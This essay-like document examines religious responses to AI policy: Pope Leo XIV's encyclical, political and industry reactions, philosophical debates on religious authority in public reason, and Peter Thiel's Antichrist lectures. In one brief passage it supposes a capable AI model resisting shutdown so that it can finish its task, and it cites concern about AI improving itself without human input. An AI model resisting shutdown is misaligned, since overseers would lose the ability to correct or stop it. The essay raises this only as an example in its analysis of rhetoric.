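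In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes the headquarters of Apple and Intel, co-led a bipartisan delegation to the Vatican and spoke with Pope Leo. He then wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they would align their technology with Leo's encyclical. *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, 2026) quotes him as saying that every technology leader should follow Leo's framework and that companies should explain how they will prevent mass unemployment.

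Vance and Khanna probably do not want the same laws. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned European leaders that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Both can praise Leo because they can agree that technology should serve human dignity, and because he avoids the most divisive American questions. Congress has been arguing about whether a national AI law should override state laws. Kellerman points out that Leo does not enter that debate, although he does make some practical recommendations, such as age limits on platforms. A pope writing for the whole world could hardly take a side on American federalism, but avoiding such questions makes his text harder to enforce.

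David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, agreed with Leo that AI must serve human dignity but attacked the call for regulation. He asked what would stop governments from using sweeping power over AI, granted in the name of safety, to censor and watch their citizens. *"The Grand Humbling"*, an essay in Hale's newsletter Letters from Leo, notes that this argument is convenient for someone who invests in the companies concerned. Sacks's question is still a good one, and the answer depends on which powers the law grants. A government that can make companies report accidents gains far less control over speech than one that can approve what a chatbot tells its users.

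Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving to become a critic, wanted a different kind of encyclical. He says people are building machines that will surpass them at the things they most pride themselves on, which he calls a "grand humbling". He thinks Leo avoids this by insisting that AI cannot really think. In his view, Leo has put the Church in the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate" when it could be helping people with the question of where human meaning comes from. Hale replies that Leo spends most of the encyclical on that question. Ball also sees a tactical risk for any church that talks like a regulator. Thousands of experts can write a regulation, so a pope who sounds like one of them may lose the attention he gets for being pope.

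Other critics thought Leo had not gone far enough. Matthew Walther, the editor of a Catholic magazine, considers AI "unambiguously evil" and wanted the Church to resist it outright. From the left, Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) complains that Leo identifies injustices clearly but says little about which organised groups could fight them. Leo XIII could point to workers' associations in 1891, which supports this complaint.

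Most of the people who run AI companies did not respond to the encyclical in the first week. According to Hale, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk said nothing. Hale suspects that they hoped to outlast Leo. But Philip Larrey, a priest and philosophy professor who has introduced many technology executives to Church leaders, did not think they were paying attention to the encyclical, according to an interview summarised by LA Catholics (2026).

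### Whether the encyclical changed any policy

A month after the launch, Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was entering conversations in Congress and state legislatures about child safety and workers' rights. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reports their view and cites an official of the US bishops' conference. These experts are well placed to hear such conversations, but their job is also to make the encyclical influential. Soon after the release, Elham Tabassi, who directs an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said she did not think the encyclical would drive any legislation, though it might influence discussion.

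Tabassi's forecast had held up reasonably well by December 2026. The known results are meetings, letters and speeches, and nobody appears to have traced a federal law or agency rule to the encyclical. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from CSIS, another Washington research organisation, credits the Church with grounding the national debate in questions about what it means to be human, which American politicians had failed to do. That could be important, but it is very hard to measure.

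Even the strongest endorsement of an encyclical is weak evidence of its effect. Khanna was evidently worried about concentrated power by February 2026, when he gave a talk at Stanford called "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or the People?" Leo first addressed the subject in an encyclical three months later, which gave Khanna a respected authority to cite and an occasion to write to eight chief executives. If the companies publish replies, readers can check whether they promise anything new or only describe existing policies, such as those on child safety.

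Timing can mislead in the same way. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing", and the magazine *America* presented this as a technology company agreeing with the Church. But Anthropic's stated concern was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human input, and it could have reached that conclusion from its own research.

The encyclical may have effects that are not yet visible after seven months. One way to look for them is to track the specific suggestions in the Jesuit letter. If one later appears in a bill whose sponsor had not supported it before meeting the Jesuits, that would be fairly good evidence of influence.

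### Protestants, other faiths and campaign groups

Protestants have no pope, so their statements carry a different kind of authority. In June 2023, delegates from the churches of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, voted for a resolution on AI at their annual meeting. They urged leaders in government, industry and the churches to develop, regulate and use AI with great care, and urged Baptists to help shape the technology early instead of reacting after it had affected them. Baptist congregations govern themselves, so the resolution does not bind them. But Baptist lobbyists can tell senators that members voted for it, which Catholic lobbyists cannot say of an encyclical.

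Some Baptists have also read Pope Leo carefully, although Baptists do not accept the pope's authority. The theologian Derek Hatch, for example, published a long analysis titled *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas* (Hatch, 2026).

In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with personal access to President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote him an open letter about AI. Both were long-standing supporters of his. They favoured the rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their demand is narrower than Leo's and easier for a pro-business president to accept, since it leaves most of the industry alone. Their approach also depends heavily on their relationship with one politician.

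Moore later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed, as did leading computer scientists and politicians who agree on very little else. A signature commits only the person who gives it, so Benanti's does not make the ban Catholic teaching, although a reader who sees "papal adviser" beside his name could easily think it does.

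Campaigners for restrictions on AI gain legitimacy from their association with religious figures, just as AI companies do. The Future of Life Institute pays Brian Boyd to work with religious groups, and a friar's name on a petition helps show that people other than programmers worry about superintelligence. Boyd discussed AI companies' motives for consulting clergy fairly, but his employer wants restrictions on those companies and benefits if religious leaders take its side.

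The clearest text shared by religions outside Christianity is the Rome Call, the Vatican's voluntary pledge on AI ethics. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed it at the Vatican in January 2023. Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and other leaders signed it in July 2024 in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb had shown how destructive a technology can be. The signatures show that the principles are widely acceptable, but they are weaker evidence of what each religion would have proposed by itself, because the Vatican and its first corporate partners had settled the principles in 2020. Governments may also have interests in such events. The Abu Dhabi forum is based in the United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI.

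Religious arguments can also favour building faster. Peter Thiel has argued that the Antichrist could take power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI, and that a world government strong enough to stop the technology would be a tyranny. A Christian who accepts this may fear regulation more than AI itself. Thiel said that Leo, by calling for regulation, was acting as a "Chinese communist agent", but this insult does not show what is wrong with any particular law. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells AI software to governments, so he has a financial interest in the outcome.

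Many believers want to build AI themselves. In late 2025 the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome hosted a forum for people from more than 160 organisations interested in guiding AI by Catholic social teaching. Catholic News Agency reports that Pope Leo sent them a message. Longbeard, which makes a Catholic chatbot called Magisterium AI, sponsored the forum.

### What religious bodies gain

The magazine America describes the Church's voice on AI as "unique" and "unbiased", in contrast to the companies that lobby Congress. The Church does differ from those companies in not selling frontier models. But rules about work, privacy and liability would affect its budget, because it runs hospitals, schools and charities that employ many people and may use AI to save money. America is also not a neutral source, since it is a Jesuit magazine reporting on a Jesuit campaign.

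Churches also want to be relevant. The theologian James Keating, quoted in Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*, argues that no other global body can bring morality and human dignity into the discussion of AI, and that even in secular Europe "the Church is the only game in town". The religious leaders who signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima would presumably disagree, as would UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Keating's claim does explain why AI is an attractive subject for a church that has lost influence over marriage and schooling in much of Europe. People are anxious about what makes them human, and the Church has long addressed that question.

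The encyclical drew attention from people outside the Church. Fortune (2026) describes one viral post captioned "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)" and another about "the atheism leaving my body" when the pope called AI a new Tower of Babel. It attributes the enthusiasm partly to a feeling among young people that few other leaders take AI's effects seriously. These reactions don't show that anyone joined the Church, since the second post uses a popular joke format and people can like a pope's politics without practicing Catholicism.

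Individual supporters gain in more ordinary ways. Hale ends his account of the controversy by calling his readers the fastest-growing Catholic community in the country and asking them to subscribe or donate. Michael Baggot, a priest who explained "disarm" to American radio listeners on On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, sits on the scholarly advisory board of Magisterium AI. The presenter disclosed this at the start of the programme, so listeners could take it into account.

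The questions that reveal a company's motives also apply to a church. The Vatican does well on publication, since anyone can read the whole encyclical and quote it against the Church. It has also set strict rules for AI within its own borders, so it accepts some of the limits it recommends to others. Its record on consultation is weaker. Jacobin points out that Leo did not continue the broad consultation that Pope Francis had introduced. Since Leo objects to opaque and unilateral decisions about technology, he should be able to explain who helped him write the encyclical.

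### Speaking after failure

In their 2025 letter to Congress, quoted in the National Catholic Reporter's *Bishops to US Congress*, American bishops wrote that they "are not technical experts" but that as pastors they are responsible for "the life and dignity of the human person". Bishop William Byrne gave the same reason for speaking about AI when the conference announced the letter in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. The bishops' lack of technical training matters little when they discuss who should bear the cost of lost jobs, but it would matter a great deal if they tried to say which safety test a model should pass.

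The Church's history of child abuse is a much more serious objection, because it concerns the subject on which bishops do claim authority. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, asks whether an institution with this record can advise anyone on regulation. Priests abused children for decades while secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy kept the Church from stopping it. In 1993, when Pope John Paul II first formally addressed the crisis, he treated abuse mainly as sin and devoted a paragraph to condemning media sensationalism. American bishops reformed their rules only after the Boston Globe's investigation in 2002.

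Hurley sees a change in Leo, who thanks journalists in *Magnifica Humanitas* for helping the Church to reform. Hurley thinks the experience puts the Church in a "unique position" to advise on AI, because it knows how an organisation with good intentions can protect itself at the expense of the people it serves. He also admits that the Church has not fully accepted the sharing of power that child protection requires.

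Southern Baptists have a similar history. In 1995 their convention apologised for its part in defending slavery, and in 2022 it apologised to survivors of sexual abuse after outside investigators found that its leaders had ignored and resisted those survivors for years.

A legislator can learn from these failures without deciding whether the churches have reformed. Both institutions had high moral ideals and many sincere members, and both failed to correct themselves until outsiders forced the facts into public view. Olah said at the Vatican that sincere people at AI companies also work under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. That is a strong reason to give inspectors and journalists access to those companies, regardless of what Leo has written about AI.

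## When religious authority is a good reason in a policy argument

A legislator who learns that the pope wants AI regulated still has to decide how much the pope's opinion should count. Nobody can check everything, so people reasonably accept a great deal on authority, including most of what they know about medicine. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats an appeal to expert opinion as an argument with a standard form:

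1. This person is an expert in a certain field.
2. The person says that a claim is true.
3. The claim belongs to that field.
4. So the claim is plausibly true.

The conclusion is provisional. Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, pairs this form of argument with a set of critical questions, and a listener who asks one of them can withhold belief until somebody answers it. Is the person an expert on this particular point? Do other experts agree? Does the person gain anything if we believe the claim? Can we check the reasons? A cardiologist who recommends a heart drug has the relevant expertise, but if the manufacturer pays her, she also has a stake in being believed. The drug may still work, but listeners need more evidence than her recommendation.

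When a religious leader gives reasons for a position, those reasons can make the leader's authority unnecessary. In *How I Learned to Fear AI*, Plotz (2026), a professor of English, recalls thinking of Galileo and feeling dread at the news that Leo XIV's first encyclical was about AI. Plotz came to admire the letter after reading it closely, because Leo claimed no infallibility and made his case "with words and words alone". Leo's office probably helped the letter get a hearing, but readers convinced by its arguments don't need to rely on the pope's authority to accept its conclusions.

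### Facts, morals and revelation

People who want to know how a language model works would do better to ask an engineer than a bishop, even if they are Catholic, since Catholics do not believe that ordination gives anyone knowledge of software. Clergy are better placed to report other facts. Mizrahi (2019) distinguishes appeals to expertise from arguments "from position to know", in which the source needs no special training, like a witness to a road accident. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor, is in a position to know whether his congregation is frightened of AI.

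Moral claims are about what people owe one another. Catholics should take the principles in an encyclical such as Leo XIV's very seriously, though they have more room to disagree about whether a particular law would serve those principles. For non-Catholics, the weight of the pope's moral opinion depends on whether anyone can be a moral expert.

A claim about what God wills can be decisive for people who accept both the revelation and the person interpreting it. Others reject the first step of Walton's form. An atheist doesn't think there is a field of knowledge about God's will, and a Muslim thinks God has spoken but doesn't regard the pope as an authority on what God said.

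Preachers often combine these claims in one sentence. Suppose a preacher says that God made children for love, so parents should not leave them with chatbots, which make them lonelier. Only believers have reason to accept the claim about God on the preacher's authority. Any parent can consider the moral judgement about leaving children with chatbots, and psychologists can test whether chatbots make children lonelier.

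### Whether anyone is a moral expert

An astronomer can prove her expertise to people who know no astronomy by predicting an eclipse to the minute. No similar event could prove that a bishop was right about what an employer owes workers whom AI replaces. You have to use your own moral judgement to identify a moral expert, but that judgement is what you hoped the expert would improve. The supposed experts also disagree, and some have been terribly wrong. Southern Baptist leaders once defended slavery, while many abolitionists argued against it on Christian grounds.

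Some people seem to be better than others at moral judgement. Someone who has served on a hospital ethics committee for twenty years has seen what happened to families after each kind of decision. She may know which facts matter, notice a person everyone else forgot, or spot that a rule contradicts one the committee adopted last year. Others can partly check this skill, because they can often recognise that a point is important once she raises it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

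A bishop's moral judgment is a reason to listen to her and reconsider, but a weaker reason to defer to her. You can act on a weather forecast without understanding meteorology, but a government minister who bans a product only because a bishop called it wrong can't explain the ban to the manufacturer or work out whether it should cover the next product. Clergy have some moral expertise, especially about subjects such as work and death that their traditions have argued over for centuries. Nurses, judges and philosophers have some too, and legislators will learn more from any of them by asking for reasons than for a verdict.

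### Rawls, Habermas and Wolterstorff

Suppose the legislator is a devout Catholic, for whom Leo's word is a good reason. The law she votes for will also bind people who do not accept his authority, and philosophers disagree about whether she may rely on it.

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) concluded that citizens use political power properly only if they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. Rawls called this public reason. It appeals to political values such as equal liberty, fair opportunity and the general welfare.

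The restriction covers only constitutional essentials and basic justice, and it applies only to judges, officials and candidates for office when they argue about those questions in public. Churches belong to what Rawls calls the background culture, so Leo is free to make theological arguments. The duty is moral, and Rawls did not want courts to enforce it. He also applied it to secular philosophies of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives the example of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. A senator who argued for speeding up AI solely to fill the universe with happy digital minds would break the same rule as one who relied on the Book of Revelation.

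Under what Rawls called the proviso, even officials may bring their religion into a political argument at any time, provided that "in due course" they also give political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. He thought the American civil rights movement had met this condition, because its religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values. Speakers don't have to turn their theology into secular language. *Religion in the Public Square* (2007) explains that Martin Luther King could quote the Hebrew prophets as long as he was also able to give independent public reasons for the laws he wanted. Rawls did not settle how soon those reasons must follow, or who has to supply them.

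In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas instead draws the line between public debate and state institutions. He would let citizens argue in purely religious terms even if they have no secular reason to offer. But only secular reasons should count inside parliaments, courts and ministries, and a parliament's presiding officer should be able to strike religious justifications from the minutes. People have to translate a religious idea into terms everyone can follow before it reaches those institutions. Habermas wants non-religious citizens to help with the translation, because religious traditions may express moral insights that secular people have forgotten or suppressed. According to Vander Schel (2016), in *Jürgen Habermas on the (Non-)Translatability of Religious Meaning*, Habermas adopted this cooperative attitude late, and his earlier writings put more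 stress on subordinating religious belief to rational criticism.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, objects that such rules burden believers unfairly. Many believers think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith, and they "do not view it as an option" but as a religious duty. Asking them for separate secular reasons means asking them to set that duty aside. Habermas, who quotes the passage, finds the objection "rather compelling", so he exempts ordinary citizens. Wolterstorff would also let legislators act on religious reasons. Habermas replies that a religious majority could then impose laws without giving the minority any justification it could assess.

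Wolterstorff's objection is strong for ordinary citizens and weaker for legislators. If a legislature bans companion chatbots because they are idols, an atheist who relied on one loses it without hearing a reason she could weigh or dispute. If the legislature had cited evidence that these chatbots worsen depression, she could have challenged the evidence. A devout legislator who has to give a reason like this may still believe that the chatbots are idols and say so, but must give up the law if there is no such reason. This burden falls more often on believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of public reason may concede this but call it a justified result of making laws acceptable to everyone they bind.

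### Paragraph 105, argued twice

In paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls for named responsibility at each stage of AI development. Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses tumours in older women. The firm that supplied the training scans included few from women over seventy, and the developer didn't notice. The testers reported only the average accuracy across all patients, and the hospital ignored complaints from its own radiologists. Under Leo's proposal, somebody identifiable would have to answer for each failure. A Christian and a secular citizen could both defend this proposal, in quite different ways.

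| | From theological premises | From secular premises |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | God made her in God's image, so she has a worth that nobody may disregard. | She is an equal citizen and can demand reasons for a decision that may cost her life. |
| The people involved | God put human beings in charge of creation, and each must answer to God for their part. | Each could have found a mistake that the others could not, and will take more care if they may have to pay for it. |
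| The machine | It has no conscience, so it cannot answer for anything or repent. | It has no money or legal standing, so she cannot sue it. |
| The conclusion | A person must answer for what happened at each stage. | The law should require a name for each stage, or everyone will blame somebody else. |

The secular version meets Rawls's proviso, because its reasons are sufficient without mentioning God. Legislators can also test part of it by checking whether hospitals make fewer mistakes once someone is accountable for them. And it doesn't depend on Leo's disputed view of what AI is, because under present law the patient could not sue the tool even if researchers discovered that it had a conscience.

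But in the secular version, the only reason to name people is to secure care and compensation. If an insurance fund paid every injured patient quickly, and inspections prevented mistakes just as well, most of the case for naming anyone would disappear. In the theological version, the testers would still have to admit what they did, even if no court could trace the error to them, because a payment from a fund does not settle their debt to the patient or to God. Christianity also offers them forgiveness afterwards, which liability law does not.

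A translation in Habermas's sense could keep more of the original. He translates the biblical idea that humans are made in God's image into the idea that all humans have equal dignity and deserve unconditional respect. A secular citizen who accepts this can argue that the patient's dignity entitles her to an explanation from a human being as well as a cheque, and can object to the insurance fund on that ground.

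McKenna (2024), in *Jürgen Habermas's Translation of the Human Being*, argues from a Catholic standpoint that even this translation fails. She writes that it removes the Creator, so it presents human beings as autonomous, whereas the original idea presented them as creatures whose reason resembles God's. The loss matters when someone doubts that everyone has equal dignity, because Christians can say where they think that dignity comes from, while the translated premise gives the doubter no reason to accept it. Habermas also recognised that translation can lose meaning, saying that "something was lost" when sins became guilt, in a 2001 speech reported in The Irish Times' *Habermas is awarded peace prize for furthering Western democratic debate*.

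McKenna would rather have everyone state the convictions behind their arguments, because she thinks citizens understand one another well enough but disagree about fundamentals. That would make debates more honest, but the legislature would still need a reason to give the people who lost the vote.

### A claim that does not translate

Suppose a company sells an app that hears confessions and pronounces absolution. For Catholics, only a priest can absolve, so the app's absolution does nothing. A secular critic might object that the app could leak secrets or give bad advice to someone in distress. These are good reasons to regulate it, but they don't restate the Catholic claim in secular terms. An app that kept every secret and gave excellent advice would satisfy the critic, but Catholics would still consider its absolution invalid.

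The Church's authority therefore settles the matter for Catholics who accept it, and bishops can tell them not to use the app. But that authority gives a legislature with members of many faiths no public reason to ban the app. The legislature could still forbid the company from falsely claiming that the Church had approved the app, because people of any religion or none can object to false advertising.

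### Respected guests in place of an argument

An AI company asked whether its model has good values might reply that it has consulted bishops, rabbis and philosophers. This reply leaves out the second step of Walton's form, the experts' own statement about the model, because the company reports only that it consulted them. The reply may still impress people. Walton stresses in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* that expert opinion can overwhelm a person's own deliberation about right and wrong, even when the experts disagree.

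A religious scholar's praise can be evidence that an AI company behaves well, but the company chooses whom to quote. Suppose it consults 20 scholars, each of whom would have a one in ten chance of praising it even if it were behaving badly. If their opinions are independent, there is about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one would praise a badly behaved company, so a single favourable quotation is weak evidence. If the company published all 20 opinions and 15 were favourable, that would be much better evidence, because a badly behaved company would almost never get so many.

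A single guest can still give useful evidence about what they saw, such as whether the company's staff asked serious questions. Guests can also give expert evidence about their own traditions. If a rabbi checks 100 of Claude's answers about Jewish dietary law and finds mistakes in six, Anthropic can fairly cite the result as evidence that Claude usually gets the subject right. Other rabbis can check the same answers without having to trust the company.

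## Calling an opponent's view a religion

Critics also use religious comparisons to take authority away from people. Suppose an engineer warns that a very capable AI model might resist shutdown because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. A critic who replies that she belongs to a doomsday cult shifts the discussion from the model to her. Critics can then treat her argument as a creed that they don't have to rebut. They can treat a hundred researchers who agree with her as followers, whose agreement counts as only one opinion. If she answers a colleague who doubts her reasoning, she seems to be defending dogma against a heretic.

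A person whose view of AI is called a religion will find the charge hard to answer, because arguing with passion makes her sound devout and revising her forecast makes her sound like a preacher who has changed the date of a prophecy.

### Accusations from several sides

People who want AI to develop quickly often make this charge against those who warn of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen called the movement worried about AI risk a cult in 2023. In autumn 2026, Peter Thiel told an audience in Nashville that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). If that were true, the number of worried AI workers would be very weak evidence that the danger is real. But Tuddenham also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down,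 and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed the call. The three men run rival companies, so one movement's ideology does not obviously explain their agreement.

Critics of the industry make the same charge against the people who build AI. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) calls them worshippers of machines. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology "prophets" who tell the public that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) asks why society is betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs", and points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors relies heavily on the claim that AGI is close.

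Maréchal rightly complains that many people in public debate now treat the believers' conclusions as settled fact without examining the beliefs behind them. But she describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", which makes belief in it much easier to call cult-like. OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do, which requires none of these qualities.

### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

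The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a broader accusation in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were early transhumanists who hoped to overcome ageing and scarcity. Singularitarians want to bring about the Singularity, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalists are a largely online community that tries to reason with less bias, and many worry about AI. Longtermists think protecting the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

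Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Their main comparison is with eugenics, and the religious elements in their account are the promise of utopia and a machine they describe as "presumably all-knowing".

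Critics apply the charge of religion to safety advocates as well as to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Safety researchers work on alignment, which means trying to make an AI system act according to human values. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) explains that Gebru and Torres do not accept alignment with the values of Silicon Valley engineers as a safeguard. Their objection to letting a few engineers choose the values is reasonable, and Leo XIV makes a similar one.

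Membership of the bundle is weak evidence of what a particular person believes. Globaia, an organisation that turned the paper into a simplified guide, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to them.

The grouping also hides an important agreement. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can design safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. People who fear extinction and want a ban on superintelligence would mostly agree. Whatever a reader thinks about eugenics, there is a good reason for this recommendation. Testers can list what a tumour-detection tool has to get right, but they cannot write such a list for a system that is supposed to do everything.

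### Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Thiel makes the most elaborate religious accusation in the debate. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who deceives the world shortly before its end. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel treated the Antichrist partly as a type of person, with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025. Tickets cost $200 and the organisers banned phones, but recordings leaked. In 2026 he spoke on the subject in Paris, Rome and Nashville.

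Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI could destroy civilisation. He argues that frightened people will want somebody to prevent this, and that only a power that reaches every country could be sure of doing so. He therefore equates the choice in the early atomic-age slogan "one world or none" with the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. A world state would leave its subjects no other country to escape to, and he expects it to become a tyranny.

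Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel's prediction that the Antichrist will gain power by "talking about Armageddon non-stop" and by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel says that a few centuries ago the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that today he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". The Antichrist's "legionnaires", he says, are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone.

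Thiel also has an economic argument, which *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out. When an economy grows, two groups can both become richer, but when it stagnates, one can gain only what the other loses, which leads to conflict. AI appears to be the only technology likely to produce much growth soon, so people should accept somewhat more risk from it. This is an ordinary argument about risks and benefits, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the Antichrist. It also leaves out the option of using existing AI models for growth while slowing the development of more dangerous ones.

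Thiel's fear of world government applies best to a global ban on superintelligence. One country could defeat the ban by ignoring it, so somebody would have to inspect data centres everywhere and punish violators. Whoever ran the inspections could misuse that power. But countries already allow international inspections of nuclear sites without a world government. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later, which suggests that inspection bodies are more likely to be too weak than too strong.

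Most proposed AI rules need no international body. If one country makes hospitals liable for their software's errors, its parliament can repeal the law, and patients and companies can go elsewhere. Thiel would need to explain how such a law leads to a world state.

Thiel's examples don't fit his description either. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of ever more capable AI, not all of science. Bostrom, whom Thiel counts among the Luddites, helped found the modern transhumanist movement, so he also belongs to the TESCREAL bundle.

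Tuddenham reports that in Nashville, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Leo XIV of exploiting public fear of AI to make themselves popular, and said that Leo wanted to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. Even if Leo had that motive, a legislator would still have to decide whether his proposals were good. Motycka sat through the Nashville series, about six hours over four Mondays, and reports in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that the series never delivered what its title promised.

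The published version differs from the lectures. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel and Sam Wolfe wrote for First Things in 2026, argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. Its main suspect for the Antichrist is the theologian Hans Küng, who sought world peace through dialogue between religions. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator, but that portrait comes from the lectures.

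### Thiel's business interests

Thiel's company Palantir sells to armies, police forces and intelligence services. The Guardian's *The gospel according to Peter Thiel* reports that his investment firm, Founders Fund, put money into OpenAI and SpaceX. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". In *Pourquoi l’Église de Léon XIV dit non*, Gressani (2026) interviews Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit priest and senior official in the Vatican's department for culture and education. Spadaro says that a divided world increases demand for Palantir's products and a more cooperative one would restrict them.

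Both critics allow that Thiel may be sincere. He has complained about technological stagnation for decades, and he once funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* points out. His interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but not evidence of where it goes wrong.

Thiel's record on surveillance is more damaging because it bears on his argument. In San Francisco he named financial surveillance as part of an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that Americans can no longer escape taxation by moving money abroad. Yet Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel favoured "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as the way to a global peace under American leadership. Someone who fears a worldwide power that nobody can escape should also fear that kind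 of coordination. Thiel has partly admitted the problem by calling the United States the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the katechon, the force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds the Antichrist back.

### Replies from theologians

Theologians disagree with Thiel about what the Bible says. In Paul's letter, "peace and safety" is what complacent people are saying when the end surprises them, not the Antichrist's slogan. Michaelson, a scholar of religion, argues that Thiel reverses the passage by distrusting people who warn of the end, when Paul praises those who expect it.

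In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. He writes that in the Bible "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate", so nobody could pick one to avoid the other. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus, and thinks they cast the technology entrepreneur as the katechon. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* adds that Thiel's teacher, the French thinker René Girard, read the Bible as exposing violence, and so could not have approved of turning state force into a sacred protector.

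These replies matter to Christians who might follow Thiel because he quotes scripture, but his political claim could be correct even if he has misread Paul. Joe Lonsdale, a friend and colleague of Thiel's, defends the lectures on roughly this ground. His *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* treats the Antichrist as an old model that can help people think about new problems.

Spadaro takes the political claim more seriously. According to him, Thiel told the Rome audience that a third world war was well under 20 per cent likely, a just peace perhaps 20 per cent, and an unjust peace, which secures calm by giving up freedom, about 60 per cent. Spadaro agrees that peace can hide injustice, and cites the Yalta agreement of 1945, which in his view made Europe stable by leaving half the continent in subjection.

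Spadaro objects that Thiel has protected the theory from refutation. If "peace and safety" is the mark of the Antichrist, anyone who calls for restraint or cooperation becomes suspect. Spadaro compares this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife, since either answer concedes the accusation.

Other critics also accuse Thiel in religious terms. The friar Paolo Benanti called Thiel's thought a political heresy in an essay that Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* summarises. According to that summary, Benanti portrays Thiel as looking to a despotic world government for salvation, which is almost the opposite of what Thiel said in San Francisco. The essay's title asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Thiel referred to this in First Things, where he wrote that the reaction in Rome had made him more sympathetic to Pope Benedict.

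In December 2026, Smiley argued in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel had made a case for himself as a candidate, because he has extreme wealth, influence, and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. People have previously called Peter the Great, Mussolini and several popes the Antichrist. Because the description fits so many powerful people, it doesn't help much in deciding which of them to stop.

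### The genetic fallacy

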